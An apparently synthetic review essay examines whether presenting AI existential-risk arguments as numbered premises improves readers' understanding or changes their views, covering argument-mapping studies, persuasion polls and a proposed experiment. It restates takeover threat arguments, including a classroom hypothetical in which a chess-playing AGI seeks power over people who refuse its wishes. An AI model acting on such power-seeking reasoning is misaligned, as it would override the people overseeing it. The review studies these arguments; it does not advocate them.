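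This especially affects the finding about values. Adding a premise that both sides would accept, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad, raises the base rate for values without creating any conflicts. And when guests don't state their moral views, perhaps because the interviewer never asks, the models may supply the same uncontroversial ones to both sides and miss a real difference. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, disagreed on largely moral grounds about whether permanently losing power would be a catastrophe.

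The main result changed less between the versions. In both, causal claims and forecasts were more common among the roots than their base rates would predict. This was also true of definitions in the earlier version, but not in the revised one.

The authors defend adding premises by assuming that a speaker is trying to be coherent, so a reader can work out what the argument needs. This assumption narrows the possibilities, but there is often more than one way to fill a gap, as Caplan's repair of Yudkowsky's argument showed.

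Using several models may not solve the problem, because models tend to give similar answers about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question. The middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. If a guest expressed only a vague worry, two models might both fill in premises about losing control, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the guest held those premises. Truong and her co-authors could test for this by showing guests the chains attributed to them.

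### Thousands of pairs from 193 conclusions

The figures for existential risk come from 7,477 disagreeing pairs, but these pairs combine just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one unusual optimistic conclusion can appear in more than 100 pairs.

The paper accounts for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. It draws 2,000 random samples of the conclusions on each side, allowing repeats, and recalculates the results each time. Causal roots exceed their base rate by 11.5 percentage points. The resampled 95% interval for that excess runs from 6.4 to 16.9 points, which is above zero but about six times as wide as the interval of 10.6 to 12.4 points that would apply if every pair were independent.

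Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it treats each conclusion as independent. The models extracted about five conclusions from each guest's appearance, and conclusions from the same guest are likely to share premises.

The interval also leaves out mistakes by the models. Two models worked separately, and only 74% of the final divergences about existential risk were found by both. They agreed on the exact location for 60%. According to the paper, the gap between these figures comes from differences in where the models place a conflict, not in which conflicts they find. When both models found a divergence, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. Humans checked only the extraction of chains, so agreement between models is the main evidence of reliability for these later steps.

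An error rate of that size could affect the split between causal claims and forecasts, which are easy to confuse. For example, "Gradual progress will leave time for guardrails" is arguably both. Such errors are less likely to explain why the two types together are so far above their combined base rate.

The five types also don't cover disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Andreessen thought that existential risk arguments made no testable predictions, and the models classed his disagreement with Yudkowsky about this as factual. In other pairs, the authors reclassified disputes about whether probability estimates were valid as evaluative. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work could treat such disputes separately. This would be worth doing, because Barnett and colleagues and FRI's sceptics raised similar objections.

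### Reasons given on one podcast

Fridman chooses the guests and asks the questions, so a premise may be missing from a chain just because he didn't ask about it. In the earlier version of the study, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the speakers on AI risk, and about 88% of the speakers were men. According to the study, the guests are not a random sample of opinion, but many of them influence large audiences. The study also cites the advantages of having the same interviewer throughout and conversations long enough for guests to explain themselves.

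The interviews being compared were also recorded years apart, with Dalio on episode 54 and Altman on episode 367. Some of the disagreements about the future may exist only because one guest spoke before ChatGPT came out and the other spoke after.

People may also give reasons in public other than the ones that convinced them. An executive might avoid mentioning a danger that could alarm investors, and an activist might choose the argument that is easiest to explain. The authors reply that they are describing the opinions people express, and don't claim to capture everything a speaker thinks or assume that the speaker is sincere. That is a reasonable limit for a study of public debate, but it means a root divergence is not necessarily a crux. For example, nobody asked LeCun whether he would worry more if he believed that an AI disaster would leave no second chance.

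A single interview may also reveal only some of the premises that matter to a speaker. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in forecasts written by language models, though not about AI risk. The researchers had a model predict the winner of each of 59 basketball games nine times from a fixed set of scouting reports, and looked for factual questions on which its forecasts differed. Two forecasts of a game typically revealed four such questions, and nine revealed 28. For 15 forecasting questions about politics, economics and science, the number levelled off at about five.

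Questions extracted from a single forecast left out many of the important ones found by comparing several forecasts. When Reber and colleagues asked models to name the important questions in advance, the models' answers matched the later disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have. People may be more consistent than language models, but the same guest could still give different reasons to another interviewer or on another day. Comparing several interviews with each guest would show which premises keep coming up.

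## Does laying out premises help readers or change minds?

A numbered argument could affect a reader in three ways. She might understand it better and be able to say which claims the conclusion depends on. She might judge it better by noticing a missing premise or a word that changes meaning. Or she might change her view of the conclusion. Any of these can happen without the others. People can understand an argument and still miss its flaw, and bad arguments often change people's minds.

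The best evidence on whether laying out premises improves understanding and judgement comes from philosophy teaching and doesn't concern AI. Studies about AI mostly measure whether people changed their views.

### Twelve weeks of drawing arguments

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students turned passages from philosophy papers into argument maps. On these maps, premises that support a conclusion only together share a bracket, independent reasons have separate brackets, and implicit premises have dashed borders.

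Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students. To recruit them, the researchers mainly looked for people who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place. At the start and end of the semester, both groups took a logical reasoning test from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.04. An effect size of 1 would mean that the groups differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. They seem to have calculated 0.71 using the variation in how much students improved. Students' actual scores varied more, and using that variation instead gives an effect size of only about 0.5. The comparison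 group also started with slightly higher scores, and adjusting for this reduces the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays on the same topics by 44 students from an introductory lecture course. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay gave the seminar students an average of 7.5 out of 9 for understanding the arguments, and the lecture students 5.8. The effect size for the essays overall was 0.87 (interval 0.26 to 1.48).

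The seminar students seem to have become better at understanding and judging arguments, but the maps may not be the reason. They also practised for at least ten hours a week, worked in small groups and received detailed written feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of the maps from the rest of the course. The students weren't assigned at random either.

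Some earlier trials of argument mapping had found gains of a similar size, but many had no comparison group, and most used a different test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. When students in more recent studies took both tests, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large as the effect on the California test.

### Why reading a list is different

A student who draws an argument map has to decide which sentences are premises, which premises depend on one another, and what the author has left unstated. Her instructor then tells her what she got wrong. Common mistakes in the seminar included treating premises that depend on each other as independent reasons and leaving out important assumptions.

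Someone who reads Bensinger's five premises doesn't practise any of this, because he has already made those decisions for her. If he made a mistake, she may not notice. She can't tell from the numbering alone whether refuting premise 2 would defeat the argument or only remove one of several reasons for its conclusion. She might also spend ten minutes on the list, while the seminar students spent about 120 hours on their maps.

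The Princeton results therefore don't measure how much a numbered list helps its readers. They are better evidence that it helps to work out an argument's structure yourself, as Chalmers did when he couldn't see the structure of Yudkowsky's argument.

### Can readers tell a good AI argument from an irrelevant one?

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), written for the research group AI Impacts, sets out ten short arguments as numbered premises and lists a few counterarguments below each. One of them, the "second species" argument, is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that a species with even better abilities would dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species.

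AI Impacts then tested the arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

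Some people got a control argument instead. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that short, explicit arguments will help the public judge AI risk. But participants may have meant that they were convinced about the music. Only two of the real arguments did worse than the control at raising participants' probability of catastrophe, so some participants may have noticed that the control was irrelevant to the question.

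In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). Some of the movement was probably noise, because people using a slider changed their answers more often, and it is hard to select the same number twice on a slider.

The counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first poll, which included them, 21 people lowered their probability, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. Whether an author includes objections may therefore matter more than whether the premises have numbers.

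The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's probabilities. One reader of the results pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants were already giving a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who lowers her estimate from 11% towards 5% in response may be reasoning well, even though the argument was meant to make her more worried. A change in someone's probability is therefore a poor measure of how well she has judged an argument.

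### Students who argued for the danger

In spring 2011 Geoff Anders spent three sessions with each of his two undergraduate classes trying to convince them that AGI would soon cause human extinction. He reports in *AGI threat persuasion study* (2011) that he used both "rational and non-rational methods". Surveys before and after showed a statistically significant shift toward expecting AGI to have a larger and worse impact. The shift is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it was not necessarily large.

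Anders wanted the students to come up with the ideas themselves. Readers quoted some of his classroom dialogue in *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a forum discussion of the study. In one exercise, the class made plans for an AGI whose goal was to become the best possible chess player. Anders objected that a thunderstorm could cut off its power. Once the plan included a backup generator, he asked what the AGI would do if people didn't want to install one. The students were working out why an AGI with a harmless goal might seek power over people.

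He also gave the case in numbered steps, as the "AGI Apocalypse Argument". In shortened form, it ends like this:

- **12.** For almost any goals an AGI might have, pursuing them with an overwhelmingly large impact on the world would be a catastrophe for humans.
- **13.** Therefore, if people invent an AGI with almost any goals, there will be a catastrophe.
- **14.** If step 13 is true and people are about to invent an AGI, disaster is close.
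- **15.** So an AGI will soon bring disaster.

The shift may have come from having to argue for the position, rather than from the numbering. People who have to argue for a position look for reasons to believe it and answer objections to it, and they may find those reasons more convincing because they thought of them themselves. This could happen just as easily if they started from an essay, or from no written argument at all. One reader in the discussion expected that people who argue for a position would move towards it unless it conflicted with their deeply held beliefs, but knew of no studies to support this.

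Anders also showed clips from *Terminator 2* and chose material he thought was "freaky". His students may also have guessed which answers he wanted. Another reader asked for control groups, such as a class taught nothing about AI and one taught that the biblical end times were near. If the second class had also become more worried about its subject, the study would be better evidence about Anders's teaching than about the argument. Anders replied that he had aimed to test a method of persuasion and was interested in trying an alternative threat.

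Several readers pointed out that the same reasoning would show that the next book someone writes will be gibberish, since almost any string of characters is gibberish. That conclusion is false because authors don't string characters together at random. Similarly, even if almost any possible goal could be dangerous for an AGI to have, the goals that developers actually give it may not be. Thorstad makes much the same objection to counting possible goals.

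A defender can add the premise that developers will probably fail to choose a safe goal. One reader argued that programmers make programs safe by testing and fixing them, and that this would be much harder with an AI that modifies itself. The premise could be true, but it needs its own argument, which steps 12 to 15 don't provide. The students' views moved towards the conclusion anyway, so their shift isn't evidence that they judged the argument well.

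### Essays, articles and a public talk

The closest thing to a comparison of formats is an older experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He asked roughly 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo.

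In the experiment, people's concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale after they read an essay about it, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The AI essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but the differences between them were not significant. One of them was a list of questions and answers, which divides the case into parts somewhat as numbered premises do. It had no clear advantage over the continuous essays, and its readers were somewhat underrepresented among the people whose concern rose most. But the essays also differed in author, length and content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of format.

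Alexander also asked about individual steps in the case for concern:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
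| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

He found little evidence that essays focusing on particular steps were more persuasive about those steps than the other essays were. He suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised their answers to every question, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, premises are harder to use for locating disagreement, because a reader's answers about them might partly reflect how she already feels about the conclusion. The premise she rates lowest may then not be the one that explains her doubt.

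Field's randomised experiment tested four prose readings on AI experts, with no numbered version, and found no clear effect on their views. The experts liked an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell best, so readers can prefer one argument to another without changing their minds much.

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 appeared to have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions. The surveys asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment is if AI companies continue largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

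People who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The opposed forecasters in FRI's project also moved little after weeks of discussion. This pattern suggests that people change their estimates most when the arguments are new to them, but Alexander found only a slightly larger effect among readers with little knowledge of AI risk.

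The Harvard study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, one of the study's two authors. Even if the whole rise was real, it shows that an hour of talk and discussion can persuade people, but not that laying out premises does.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have given people the same case about AI risk as either numbered premises or prose and compared the results. In 2018, Cullen and colleagues were running similar laboratory studies of argument maps, in which one group saw diagrams and the other saw matching descriptions in words. A study like these could test numbered arguments about AI.

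Researchers could write an argument like Carlsmith's both as a numbered list and as an essay, with the same claims, examples and objections. They would then make a faulty copy of each by removing a premise that the conclusion needs. Each participant would read one of these four versions, chosen at random. A control group would read something unrelated, to show how much answers change without any argument.

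Each outcome needs its own test:

- **Understanding:** Participants say what would follow if a particular premise were false.
- **Judgement:** Participants rate how well the argument supports its conclusion. The layout helps if it widens the gap between their ratings of the complete and faulty versions. If it raises both ratings equally, it only makes the argument look better.
- **Change of view:** Participants give their probability of catastrophe after reading and again a month later. Only half of them should give one beforehand, as in Alexander's experiment, in case people try to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

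The researchers should also test whether the numbers help people find their cruxes. Participants who doubt the conclusion could name the claim they find least convincing, then say what they would think of the conclusion if that claim were true. If the numbered version works as its supporters hope, its readers should name a claim that would change their minds more often than other participants do.

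The same experiment should include an argument against worrying about AI, such as the distraction argument. Otherwise nobody could tell whether numbering premises makes people more worried about AI or just makes any argument more convincing.

Changes of view would be the hardest outcome to measure, because they are likely to be small. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people in each. If the changes in people's probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a two-point difference between the list and the essay would take about 900 people in each group. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation on the understanding test would take about 64 in each.
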